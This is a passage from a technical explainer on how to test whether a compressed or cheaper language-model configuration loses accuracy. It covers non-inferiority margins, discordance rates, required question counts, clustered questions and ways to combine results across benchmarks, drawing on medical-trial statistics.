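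Variation between runs of the same model is also an odd basis for the margin, because it depends on the experiment. Suppose that one run is right and the other wrong on 10% of a benchmark's questions. Their scores will typically differ by about 3 points if the benchmark has 100 questions and by about 0.3 points if it has 10,000. A company that used this variation as its margin could make the test more lenient by using fewer questions. The margin would also be wider for an erratic model than for a stable one. Kübler and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which the accuracy of reasoning models moved by up to 9% under changes that should have had no effect. A 9% margin would allow nearly any change that a company might consider.

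The 99% rule can miss a loss on a single benchmark because it uses an average. In Helcig and colleagues' own results, the 3.59-bit Llama kept 99.1% of the original's score on average, so it counted as task-lossless, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 70.8% to 68.3%. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The rule also compares the average itself, rather than the lower end of its confidence interval, with the limit. A model whose true score was exactly at the limit would therefore pass the rule about half the time, but a non-inferiority test 5% of the time.

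Helcig and colleagues call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" and also propose a stricter standard, which compares the original and compressed models' probabilities for the next token. At each position, they take the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and add these up to get the overlap. If the original gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the compressed model gives them 57%, 32% and 11%, the overlap is 57 + 30 + 10, or 97%. They call a model "distribution-lossless" if the average overlap is at least about 99%.

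This catches changes that a benchmark score would hide, but 99% is also a chosen number, and the overlap does not show whether the remaining 1% contains harmless synonyms or wrong digits. Helcig and colleagues examined such differences directly for Qwen3-8B. Over 6,531 tokens from 15 prompts, the compressed model's first choice differed from the original's 1.9% of the time, and they found only minor differences of style. That is reassuring for those prompts but is weak evidence about rare errors.

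Run-to-run variation helps investigators estimate how many questions a given margin will require. Halving the margin quadruples that number. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), a study of registered medical trials, notes that investigators may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. The EMA advises against choosing a margin merely because it is achievable. Investigators who cannot run a test large enough to rule out a harmful loss should acknowledge that they cannot show non-inferiority to the expected standard.

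### Why one number rarely suits every task

A fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% raises the failure rate from 5% to 7%, a 40% increase, while a fall from 50% to 48% increases failures by only 4%. Both falls cause the same number of extra failures over the same number of requests. But someone who relies on the 95% configuration, and perhaps no longer checks its answers, will find it much less dependable than before.

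A company can express the margin in points (an absolute margin) or as a percentage increase in failures (a relative one). The table compares both margins with the 99% rule, which is relative to the score rather than to failures.

| Current accuracy | Increase in failures after a 2-point loss | Loss that raises failures by 10% (points) | Increase in failures if the model keeps 99% of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
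| 50% | 4% | 5 | 1% |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 4% |
| 95% | 40% | 0.5 | 19% |
| 99% | 200% | 0.1 | 99% |

The 99% rule allows a larger proportional increase in failures when the original model is more accurate. At 99% accuracy, it would let the number of failures roughly double. The compressed Llama's score on GSM8K with written-out reasoning fell from 94.5% to 93.5%, which raised failures by 19%. Its score fell further on MMLU-Pro, but failures there rose by only 9%.

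The FDA had to choose between absolute and relative margins when treatment for heart attacks improved. As fewer patients died, a fixed number of percentage points became a larger share of the remaining deaths, and the old estimate of streptokinase's benefit in points no longer held. The FDA therefore used relative death rates for later clot-dissolving drugs. The tenecteplase trial had to rule out a death rate more than 14% higher than with the comparison drug, and the upper bound on the increase was 10.4%.

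An absolute margin can become too lenient as language models improve. A 2-point margin allows 10% more failures when a model scores 80%, and 40% more when its successor scores 95%. A relative margin, set as a proportion of the failure rate, adjusts automatically, but it can require an enormous experiment when failures are rare. It also becomes too wide if many of the recorded failures come from faulty questions, since these inflate the failure rate. A sensible compromise is to set both limits and apply the stricter one.

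A small average loss can also hide a large loss in one domain. If a candidate loses 10 points in one of ten equally weighted domains and nothing in the others, its average falls by only 1 point, but people who use the model only for that domain get the full 10-point loss. Losses are unlikely to spread evenly. When Helcig and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to several models' weights, performance fell more in mathematics and programming than in finding information in long texts. A company therefore needs margins for the domains that matter, as well as one for the average.

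Some of those margins should be stricter than others. The FDA generally demands a smaller M2 when a failed treatment leads to an irreversible outcome such as death. By the same reasoning, a company could accept a larger loss on suggested essay titles than on drug doses or commands that delete files. It cannot set even the strictest margins to zero, because the test would then require evidence that the candidate is better, and a candidate exactly as good as the current configuration would pass only 5% of the time. If even a small loss would be unacceptable for some requests, the company can keep the current configuration for those and use the cheaper candidate elsewhere.

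### What published claims leave out

Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found no margin stated in advance in any of them. The audit began with 17 claims, of which seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from official descriptions of models and three from software vendors' documentation. Singh excluded one because the quotation recorded for it did not appear in the source. Singh fixed the audit's rules before calculating any results.

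Ten of the remaining 16 claims used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was always a result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model had kept. Three of the 16 sources released answers to individual questions for some tasks, but none did so for the tasks on which its claim rested, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison question by question.

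Five of the claims came with too few numbers to assess. Singh applied a margin of 2 points to the other 11 and found that ten of the evaluations had enough questions to support a claim of equivalence. The exception was in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used quantization method. That evaluation used 1,838 questions, and Singh estimated that it needed 2,010. This result depends on an assumption about how often the two models disagreed, because the paper did not report that rate.

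Singh judged the evidence for the claims and did not call any of them false. Sixteen claims are too few to show how common these omissions are in the field.

The audit shows why a margin has to be set before the loss is measured. At one stage, Singh used the largest loss each source reported as that source's margin, and the number of claims with too few questions rose from one to five. Singh later returned to a margin of 2 points, because a measured loss is not a limit anybody had agreed to.

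Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. State the margin in advance.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate (the share of questions that one configuration gets right and the other wrong) beside the change in accuracy.
4. Compare the number of questions used with the number required.
5. Release the output for every question.

The third line is there because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. In 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy scores. In 128 of these, the two models got different questions right.

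The standard would make claims of equivalence much easier to check, but its first line requires developers to state a margin, not to justify it. A developer could comply by announcing a margin of 5 points without explanation. Adding a sixth line that gives the reason for the margin and the domains to which it applies would fix this.

### Losses that add up

Even a well-chosen margin limits only the loss from a single change. If a company makes ten changes in a row and tests each against the previous version with a margin of 1 percentage point, all ten could pass while the success rate fell by almost 10 points in total. A model that began with a 95% success rate would then be at about 85%, with about three times as many failures.

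Medical researchers use the term biocreep for the loss of effectiveness that can build up when each new treatment is compared only with the one before. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) gives an example with four successive treatments, in which the last is 40% less effective than the original. Careless trials make the problem worse. According to the same paper, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

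A loss of nearly 10 points is the most the tests allow, but it is very unlikely because a candidate that loses almost a full point will usually fail. Smaller losses are more likely to pass. Suppose each experiment gives an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that is half a point worse then has about a 34% chance, which rises to 80% with four times as many questions. Larger experiments therefore do not stop the drift, since they correctly pass candidates whose losses are smaller than the margin. Ten half-point losses would add up to 5 points. If some changes improved the model, the gains would offset losses, but a company looking for savings will mostly propose changes that reduce quality somewhat.

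The remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed earlier reference as well. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), on trials of migraine-prevention drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's results against a placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* (2020) avoids biocreep by comparing all the proposed treatment lengths in a single trial, instead of shortening the treatment step by step. For a language model, the reference could be last year's configuration, run again on today's questions. The company might allow each change to lose at most 1 point against the current configuration, and all changes together at most 2 points against the reference.

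Both comparisons are necessary. If the reference scored 80% and later improvements raised the current configuration to 84%, a 2-point margin against the reference alone would permit a fall from 84% to 78%. The company should replace the reference when it has good evidence of an improvement, but never merely because a new configuration has passed a non-inferiority test, since that would let small losses accumulate again.

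Testing three configurations instead of two takes about 50% more computing, and the company has to keep old software, and perhaps old hardware, working. It can avoid some of this work by storing the reference configuration's full answers and regrading them whenever the grader changes, but it will still need to run the reference configuration on new questions.

The larger problem comes as the allowance runs out. If earlier changes have used 1.5 of the 2 points, a candidate that loses nothing further is only half a point inside the limit. Showing that it is inside the limit takes about 16 times as many questions as it would if the service had lost nothing. The company then has to pay for a very large experiment, find an improvement that recovers some of the loss, or stop making changes that save money but lower quality.

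## How many test questions are needed?

The number of questions a test needs depends on the margin and on how often the two configurations' results differ on individual questions. A company can measure how often they differ only with a paired design, running both configurations on the same questions and comparing the results question by question.

### Pairing the answers

Suppose the company in the invented example gives the same 500 questions to both configurations, instead of a separate set to each. The scores are again 80% and 78%, and the answers fall into four groups.

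| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current configuration right | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| Current configuration wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 390 | 110 | 500 |

The two configurations agree on 440 of the 500 questions, and these don't affect the difference between their scores. The candidate gets 35 questions wrong that the current configuration gets right, and gets 25 right that the current configuration gets wrong, so it scores 10 questions, or 2 percentage points, lower. The discordance rate, p_d, is the share of questions on which they disagree, here 60 out of 500, or 12%.

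To find the standard error, let d be −1 for each lost question, +1 for each gained question and 0 for the rest. The average of d is the difference in accuracy, D. The square of d is 1 for every discordant question and 0 for the others, so its average is p_d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

Var(d) = p_d − D².

In the example, this variance is 0.12 − 0.0004, or 0.1196. The standard error is √(0.1196/500), or about 1.55 points, compared with 2.58 points for separate sets of questions. Pairing therefore raises the lower confidence bound from −6.2 to −4.5 points without adding questions.

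The D² term is nearly always tiny, and it is zero if the configurations are equally accurate. The variance is then exactly p_d, whatever the score. If the configurations answer separate sets of questions, the variance is 2s(1 − s), where s is the score, so it depends on how hard the benchmark is. At a score of 80% it is 0.32, and the company would need about 2.7 times as many questions as with the paired design. Miller calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" and recommends pairing wherever it is feasible.

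### Why the score hides most of the changes

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of counting these disagreements, which they called flips, for compressed models. They applied six quantization schemes to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped.

Dutta and colleagues found that gains and losses nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones. When a model answers wrongly, its two most probable options tend to be closer in probability, so a small disturbance is more likely to swap them. These extra changes roughly make up for a wrong answer's lower chance of changing to the right option. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right, whereas a right answer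 that changes always becomes wrong. Random noise has the same effect. When the researchers added a little noise to the weights of Llama-3 8B, its score on GSM8K moved only from 49.4% to 49.0%, but 8.2% of the answers flipped.

Difficulty still matters indirectly, because a model's answers rarely flip on very easy questions. Under one 4-bit scheme, Dutta and colleagues saw 8–16% of answers flip on MMLU and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. But once the company knows the discordance rate, it doesn't need the benchmark's difficulty to calculate the number of questions.

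### From the discordance rate to a number of questions

A candidate passes a non-inferiority test at the 5% level if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above −m. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference will be above −0.842 standard errors in 80% of experiments. The test therefore has 80% power when m equals 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Since the standard error is √(p_d/n), the required number of questions is

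n = (z_α + z_β)² × p_d / m²,

where z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842. The squared sum is about 6.18. With a discordance rate of 14%, a 2-point margin needs 6.18 × 0.14 / 0.02², or 2,164 questions, and a 1-point margin needs 8,656.

| Discordance rate | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin | 0.5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 138 | 310 | 1,237 | 4,947 |
| 5% | 344 | 773 | 3,092 | 12,366 |
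| 14% | 962 | 2,164 | 8,656 | 34,623 |
| 20% | 1,374 | 3,092 | 12,366 | 49,461 |

Stricter standards require more test questions. At a discordance rate of 14% and a margin of 2 points, lowering the error rate to the 2.5% that medical regulators prefer raises the number needed from 2,164 to 2,748. Raising the power to 90% instead brings it to 2,998.

If the benchmark has a fixed size, the company can rearrange the formula to find the smallest margin it can test with 80% power, which is 2.49 × √(p_d/n). At a discordance rate of 10%, that margin is about 6 points for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and about 3.5 points for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks taken from real software projects. To test a 1-point margin on either benchmark, the company has to find more tasks or, as explained below, run each task several times.

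### Discordance in published evaluations

Singh compared compressed models with their originals 1,707 times, each time on a single task. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In the most extreme case with identical scores, the compressed model missed 34 of 198 geography questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered 34 others that the original had missed. In 71% of the comparisons, the evaluation was too small to show either equivalence within 2 points or a significant difference.

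Singh used these discordance rates to calculate how many questions each benchmark would need for a 2-point margin. MMLU, with a median rate of 14.0%, needs 2,164. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has a median rate of 4.8% and needs 749, about a third as many, even though the original models scored lower on it (a median of 37%, compared with 49% on MMLU). If the two models being compared answered separate sets of questions, both benchmarks would need more than 7,000. Singh concludes that the number of questions needed depends on discordance and can't be judged from intuitions about difficulty.

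The arithmetic is right, but the contrast between these two benchmarks is probably due in good part to the age of the compressed models. Singh's data combine 1,398 comparisons of models that hobbyists and others compressed around 2023 with 309 comparisons of more recent versions of Llama 3.1 from a single vendor. The median discordance rate was 13.7% in the older group and 4.8% in the newer one. The comparisons for GPQA and five other benchmarks add up to exactly 309, and those for MMLU and the remaining four add up to exactly 1,398, so every MMLU figure seems to come from the older models and every GPQA figure from the newer ones. A company making a gentle change to a modern model might need far fewer than 2,164 questions on MMLU.

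For inference-time changes, the number of questions needed depends heavily on whether the model samples its answers. The discordance rate was around 2% in Kübler and colleagues' reruns and supposedly harmless changes, and at that rate a 2-point margin needs only 310 questions. Between Kaplan's two runs of an unmodified model at temperature 0.7, the rate was 22.5%. The same margin then needs about 3,500 questions, even if the candidate is identical to the current configuration.

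Singh also compared two compressed models. GPTQ and AWQ are methods of 4-bit quantization, and each uses a sample of text, called calibration data, to determine how to round the model's weights. Singh applied both to Qwen2.5-7B, repeated the process with five different samples, and tested every version on the same 1,000 questions from GSM8K. The average scores were 74.28% for GPTQ and 73.70% for AWQ, a difference of 0.58 points. On average, though, 9.12% of the questions were right only with GPTQ and 8.54% right only with AWQ, a discordance rate of 17.66%. By Singh's formula, a 2-point margin would have required 2,730 questions.

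Which method scored higher also depended on the calibration data. GPTQ led by 2.2, 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 points with four of the five samples and trailed by 2.3 with the other, so a team that ran only one could have reported either method as better. Singh chose this case because it was easy to follow, and acknowledges that it is the most extreme of eight. Its discordance rate was about 30 times the net difference, compared with a median of about 13 times. Still, the leading method changed with the calibration data in five of the eight cases.

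### Equivalence needs more questions than non-inferiority

Singh presents these sizes as requirements for an equivalence test with 80% power. They are correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test, but at these sizes an equivalence test has only about 60% power, even when the true difference is zero.

TOST requires the candidate to pass two tests. With 2,164 questions and a discordance rate of 14%, the candidate fails the lower test if the observed difference is below −0.842 standard errors and the upper test if it is above +0.842 standard errors. Each happens 20% of the time. The candidate cannot fail both at once, so it fails one or the other 40% of the time.

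To reach 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so z_β rises from 0.842 to 1.282. The squared sum rises from 6.18 to 8.56, which increases every required number of questions by about 39%. MMLU then needs 2,998 questions for a 2-point margin and 11,990 for a 1-point margin. GPQA needs about 1,040 for a 2-point margin, and the comparison of GPTQ with AWQ needs about 3,780.

Singh explains in an appendix on method why z_α should be one-sided, but does not discuss the power term, which stays at 0.842. Medical statisticians sometimes use the same shortcut. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalence formula with the smaller constant. Using the larger constant for equivalence tests does not affect Singh's main findings about discordance, and the ten evaluations that were large enough in Singh's audit of published claims would remain so.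 A company planning an equivalence test should use the larger constant, but one that only needs to rule out a loss can use Singh's tables unchanged.

### When the candidate is slightly worse

All these numbers are for a candidate that is exactly as good as the current configuration. A change that saves money will often reduce accuracy slightly, and the test then needs more questions. If the true loss is L, the distance between the true loss and the limit is m − L instead of m, so the company should replace m² in the formula with (m − L)². The table shows the effect for a 2-point margin, a discordance rate of 14% and 80% power.

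| True change in accuracy | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1-point gain | 962 | 8,656 |
| 0.5-point gain | 1,385 | 3,910 |
| None | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| 0.5-point loss | 3,847 | 3,910 |
| 1-point loss | 8,656 | 8,656 |
| 1.5-point loss | 34,623 | 34,623 |

A company that expects to lose half a point should therefore plan for about 3,850 questions. With only 2,164, a candidate with that loss has about a 41% chance of failing, even though the loss is well within the margin. The table also shows a practical advantage of non-inferiority tests, since a small improvement makes them easier to pass but makes equivalence tests harder to pass.

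### Planning before the discordance rate is known

The formula needs a discordance rate, which the company will not know until it has run the test. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) recommends committing in advance to a cautious upper estimate based on earlier work or a small trial run. The paper calculates a slightly different quantity, the smallest loss that an ordinary two-sided significance test could detect with 80% power, which is about 2.80 × √(p_d/n).

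They illustrate it with four models and four benchmarks, comparing each model at 16 bits with a 4-bit version on 500 questions. The smallest loss they could reliably detect was 4.0 points if the discordance rate was 10%, and 2.8 points if it was 5%. The largest loss they observed was 3.2 points, for OPT-2.7B on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Whether the experiment could reliably detect a loss of that size depends on the discordance rate. They could not calculate that rate because they had kept only the total scores, though keeping the result for every question would have taken almost no extra effort.

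Zhuang and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 7,840 questions to detect a 1-point loss at a discordance rate of 10%. Their formula has the same constant as a non-inferiority test at the 2.5% level, so a company that uses that error rate can read the losses in their table as non-inferiority margins. Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin is true for the smaller constant but not for the corrected one. With a discordance rate of 14% and a 2-point margin, detection takes about 2,750 questions, and equivalence takes about 3,000 with the corrected constant.

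A bad guess about discordance wastes money, but it does not make a non-inferiority test unsafe, because the analyst calculates the standard error from the real results. Suppose a company assumes a rate of 10%, runs 1,546 questions for a 2-point margin, and finds that the true rate is 20%. A candidate with no loss then has about a 55% chance of passing instead of 80%. To protect itself, the company can have someone check the discordance rate partway through, without revealing which configuration is ahead, and enlarge the test if the rate is higher than expected. Adding questions only after a candidate has failed, by contrast, gives a bad candidate a second chance to pass by luck.

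### Several answers to the same question

When a model samples its answers, some of the discordance is due to chance. The company can reduce this part by running each configuration several times on every question and comparing average scores. Miller separates the variance of the difference into two parts. The first comes from real differences between the configurations' chances of success on each question, and sampling more answers does not reduce it. The second comes from random variation in the answers, and sampling K answers per question divides it by K.

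As an invented example, suppose the discordance rate is 14%, with 0.04 of the variance coming from real differences between the configurations and 0.10 from chance. A non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin then has the following requirements.

| Answers per question from each configuration | Variance | Questions needed | Total answers from each configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 2,164 | 2,164 |
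| 2 | 0.09 | 1,392 | 2,784 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 928 | 4,640 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 773 | 7,730 |

Repeated sampling reduces the number of questions needed but increases the total number of answers. If new questions are easy to obtain, the company should use more questions and sample one answer to each. Repetition is useful when questions are scarce, as they are for long programming tasks that an expert has to write and check. In this example, however, at least 619 questions are needed no matter how many answers are sampled per question.

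Repeating each question helps more when more of the noise is random. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that, for many pairs of models, random variation in the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. For typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, the difference needed for significance was about 11 points with one answer per question and no pairing. Pairing reduced it to 8 points, and averaging many answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. Random variation made up a larger share of the noise for closely related models. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that began from the same model, the standard error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of that from random variation. The same may well be true of two configurations of one model, since they share all their weights, though Wang's training runs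 do not show this directly.

Analysts sometimes mistakenly count repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions. Ten answers to each of 500 questions provide less information than one answer to each of 5,000, because a hard question stays hard every time. In the example above, the correct standard error is 1.0 point, but treating the answers as 5,000 separate questions would give about 0.5. Miller and Chandrahas warn against this mistake. The safe procedure is to average the answers to each question first, then calculate the variance of those averages.

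Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, though this may take less computation. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across them. At temperature 0, it always gives the more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers to the same question cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the chance of being right varies evenly from a third to 100%, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%. A company that wants to know how a new sampler affects its users also has to test it at the settings those users will get.

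### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are drawn independently, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, translations of one problem into several languages, or many tasks from the same software project. If a model misreads a passage, it may get every question about that passage wrong, so the tenth question adds less information than the first.

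Miller measured the effect of grouped questions for some of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, but the clustered standard error, which allows for questions sharing a passage, was 1.34. The DROP score was therefore only about as precise as a score from 1,000 independent questions. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the ordinary one for MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, but only 1.1 times for RACE-H, another reading test, which has about three questions per passage.

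For groups of equal size, the number of questions has to increase by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where k is the number of questions per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results are within a group. It is 0 if grouping makes no difference and 1 if all the questions in a group give the same result. With ten questions per group and a ρ of 0.05, for example, the factor is 1.45, and 2,164 questions become about 3,140.

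In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested such predictions against real results. GSM-Symbolic turns each of its templates into many arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. When Qiu scored a small mathematics model on 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so doubling the problems per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. A company would gain much more precision by finding new templates.

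The correlation was far weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Qiu also found that public results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. The simple factor above was less accurate than a version that accounted for the small number of projects and templates available.

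These figures describe the score of one model, but a non-inferiority test depends on the correlation of the differences between two configurations. Pairing removes some of the grouping effect, because a confusing passage hurts both configurations. But if a compressed cache damages answers about long documents, the candidate may do worse on every question about one document and on none about another. The company should therefore calculate ρ from the question-by-question differences in an earlier comparison of a similar change.

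Ignoring the groups makes the test too easy to pass. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a candidate whose loss is exactly at the margin passes about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

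### When the sample is small

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation is poor for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a single score contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. The intervals were also too narrow for small paired comparisons and for small benchmarks with grouped questions, even with clustered standard errors.

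Clustered standard errors are especially unreliable when there are few groups, even if each contains many questions. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups. With ten templates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because results from a single project contain no information about how projects differ.

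In a paired test, the number of discordant questions matters more than the total. Suppose two configurations agree on all 20 questions of a benchmark. The estimated variance is zero, so the confidence interval has no width and the candidate passes with any margin. But a candidate that turned 10% of answers from right to wrong, and corrected none, would produce this result 12% of the time.

The small numbers of questions calculated for low discordance rates therefore call for some caution. At a rate of 2%, the formula gives 310 questions for a 2-point margin, and only about six of them would be discordant. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small paired comparisons. These start from a broad range of possible accuracies and use the results to calculate how probable each difference is. Zhuang and colleagues suggest exact tests, which use the possible counts of discordant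 questions instead of a bell curve. Both methods take negligible computing compared with running the model, so a company has little reason to rely on the bell-curve approximation when few questions are discordant.

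## How is one decision drawn from many benchmarks?

A company usually tests a change on several benchmarks, because no single benchmark covers everything its users do. The results may disagree, but the company has to make one decision. At ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kübler and colleagues presented an exact test for comparing two configurations and three ways to combine its results across benchmarks.

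### An exact test for harm

The test uses only the discordant questions. Let b be the number of losses (the current configuration was right and the candidate wrong) and c the number of gains (the reverse). If the two configurations are equally accurate, each discordant question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. In the invented example with 35 losses and 25 gains, the p-value is about 12%.

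This is a one-sided version of a test the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It tests only whether the candidate is worse, which halves the p-value whenever the candidate scores lower and makes real losses easier to detect. Like other exact tests, it stays valid when few questions are discordant.

Kübler and colleagues drew their 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. Nearly half came from MMLU-Pro (12,032). The rest came from BBH (5,761 questions across varied, difficult reasoning tasks), MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (1,192 questions), MuSR (756 questions that test reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (541 tests of whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit). They compared quantized versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.3 70B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small with the original models. They also tested an 8-bit cache on both Llamas and a pruned version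 of the 8B model.

The null controls were an unchanged rerun of the 8B Llama and three supposedly harmless changes (different serving software, one chip instead of eight, and an older chip). They changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the outcomes, but none showed a significant loss. In the unchanged rerun, 328 of the 331 changed outcomes were in MATH and the other three were in IFEval. On those two benchmarks the model writes out its answer, so one changed token can change the tokens after it. On the other four, the grading program only compares the probabilities of the listed options.

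The share of changed outcomes is a poor indicator of loss by itself. One 8-bit version of the 8B Llama changed 8.7% of outcomes with no measured loss, while the 8-bit cache changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points.

### Three ways to combine the results

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks, as if they were one large benchmark. Every question counts equally, so large benchmarks dominate the result.

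The max-drop test suits damage concentrated in one benchmark. For each benchmark, the analyst calculates (b − c)/√(b + c), the surplus of losses measured in standard errors, and keeps the largest value. The analyst then simulates coin tosses to estimate how often the largest of six such values would be at least that high by chance.

Fisher's method combines the p-values from the six benchmarks. The analyst computes −2 Σ ln p and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, two for each benchmark. Several moderately low p-values can add up to strong evidence.

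Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 benchmarks with a discordance rate of 10%. When every benchmark lost 0.4 points, the pooled test detected the loss most often. When one benchmark lost 1.6 points and the rest lost nothing, the max-drop test did best, and the unaffected benchmarks mostly added noise. Fisher's method ranked second in both cases.

The tests also disagreed on real data. With 8-bit weights, the 8B Llama lost 17 GPQA questions and gained only 4, but small gains on the two largest benchmarks offset this in the pooled test, which gave a p-value of 0.21. The other two tests gave about 0.013. The GPQA loss could be real damage to scientific reasoning or luck. Kübler and colleagues made 17 such comparisons, and even if none of the changes had done any harm, there would have been about a 20% chance of at least one Fisher p-value that low. A fresh set of science questions would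 help settle it.

Their rule flagged a candidate if any of the three p-values was below 5%. This could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. Similarly, running a separate test on each of six benchmarks gives about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In a test for harm, however, a stricter threshold also makes real damage easier to miss, which favors a team that wants to launch.

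When a model answers each question several times, the coin-toss calculation no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues average the answers to each question, randomly swap the two configurations' averages many times, and count how often the swapped data show a loss as large as the observed one. They tested this method on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 24 answers per question. Limiting the model's context to 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its usual length, lowered accuracy from 65.6% to 58.6%, and the test easily detected the loss.

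### From "no harm found" to a limit on the loss

As Singh points out, passing these tests for harm does not certify that a candidate is safe. Singh's data include 309 comparisons between newer compressed models and their originals. Of these, 290 showed no significant difference, but only 53 were precise enough to establish equivalence within 2 points.

Kübler and colleagues published the number of losses and gains on every benchmark, so their results can be recast as non-inferiority tests. The upper bounds below are calculated from those counts and do not appear in their paper. Each bound is the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors, using the paired variance from the pooled results.

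| Model and change | Measured loss (points) | Pooled p-value | Upper bound on the loss (points) | Within a 1-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unchanged rerun | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 1.10 | No |
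| Mistral Small, 4-bit weights | 0.87 | 0.00001 | 1.20 | No |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | Below 0.00001 | 2.10 | No |

The 8-bit cache makes the 70B Llama significantly worse, but the upper bound on the loss is about half a point, so a company with a 1-point margin could accept the cache. On the 8B model, the measured loss is also below 1 point, but the upper bound is not, so the candidate fails at that margin. The 4-bit version of the 8B model narrowly fails even a 2-point margin. Nobody fixed a margin before these experiments, so the results illustrate the method but would not justify a launch.

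The half-point bound for the 70B model does not cover MATH. Kübler and colleagues left MATH out of the 70B tests because a parsing problem gave even the original model a score near zero. MATH is the benchmark of most concern because on the 8B model, the cache lowered its score by 2.0 points, the largest drop on any benchmark.

Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening tests by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the unmodified 8B model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a version of MMLU-Pro with written-out answers, and removed the questions whose outcome never changed. This left 6,807 questions, which accounted for 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache.

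That works well for detecting harm, but it creates two problems for a non-inferiority test. The same number of failures is a larger percentage of fewer questions, so a 1-point margin on the full benchmark becomes about 1.8 points on the shorter one. The changed model might also have a net loss on the discarded questions. A company could use the short version to reject bad candidates early and the full version for the final test.

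### The average or every benchmark?

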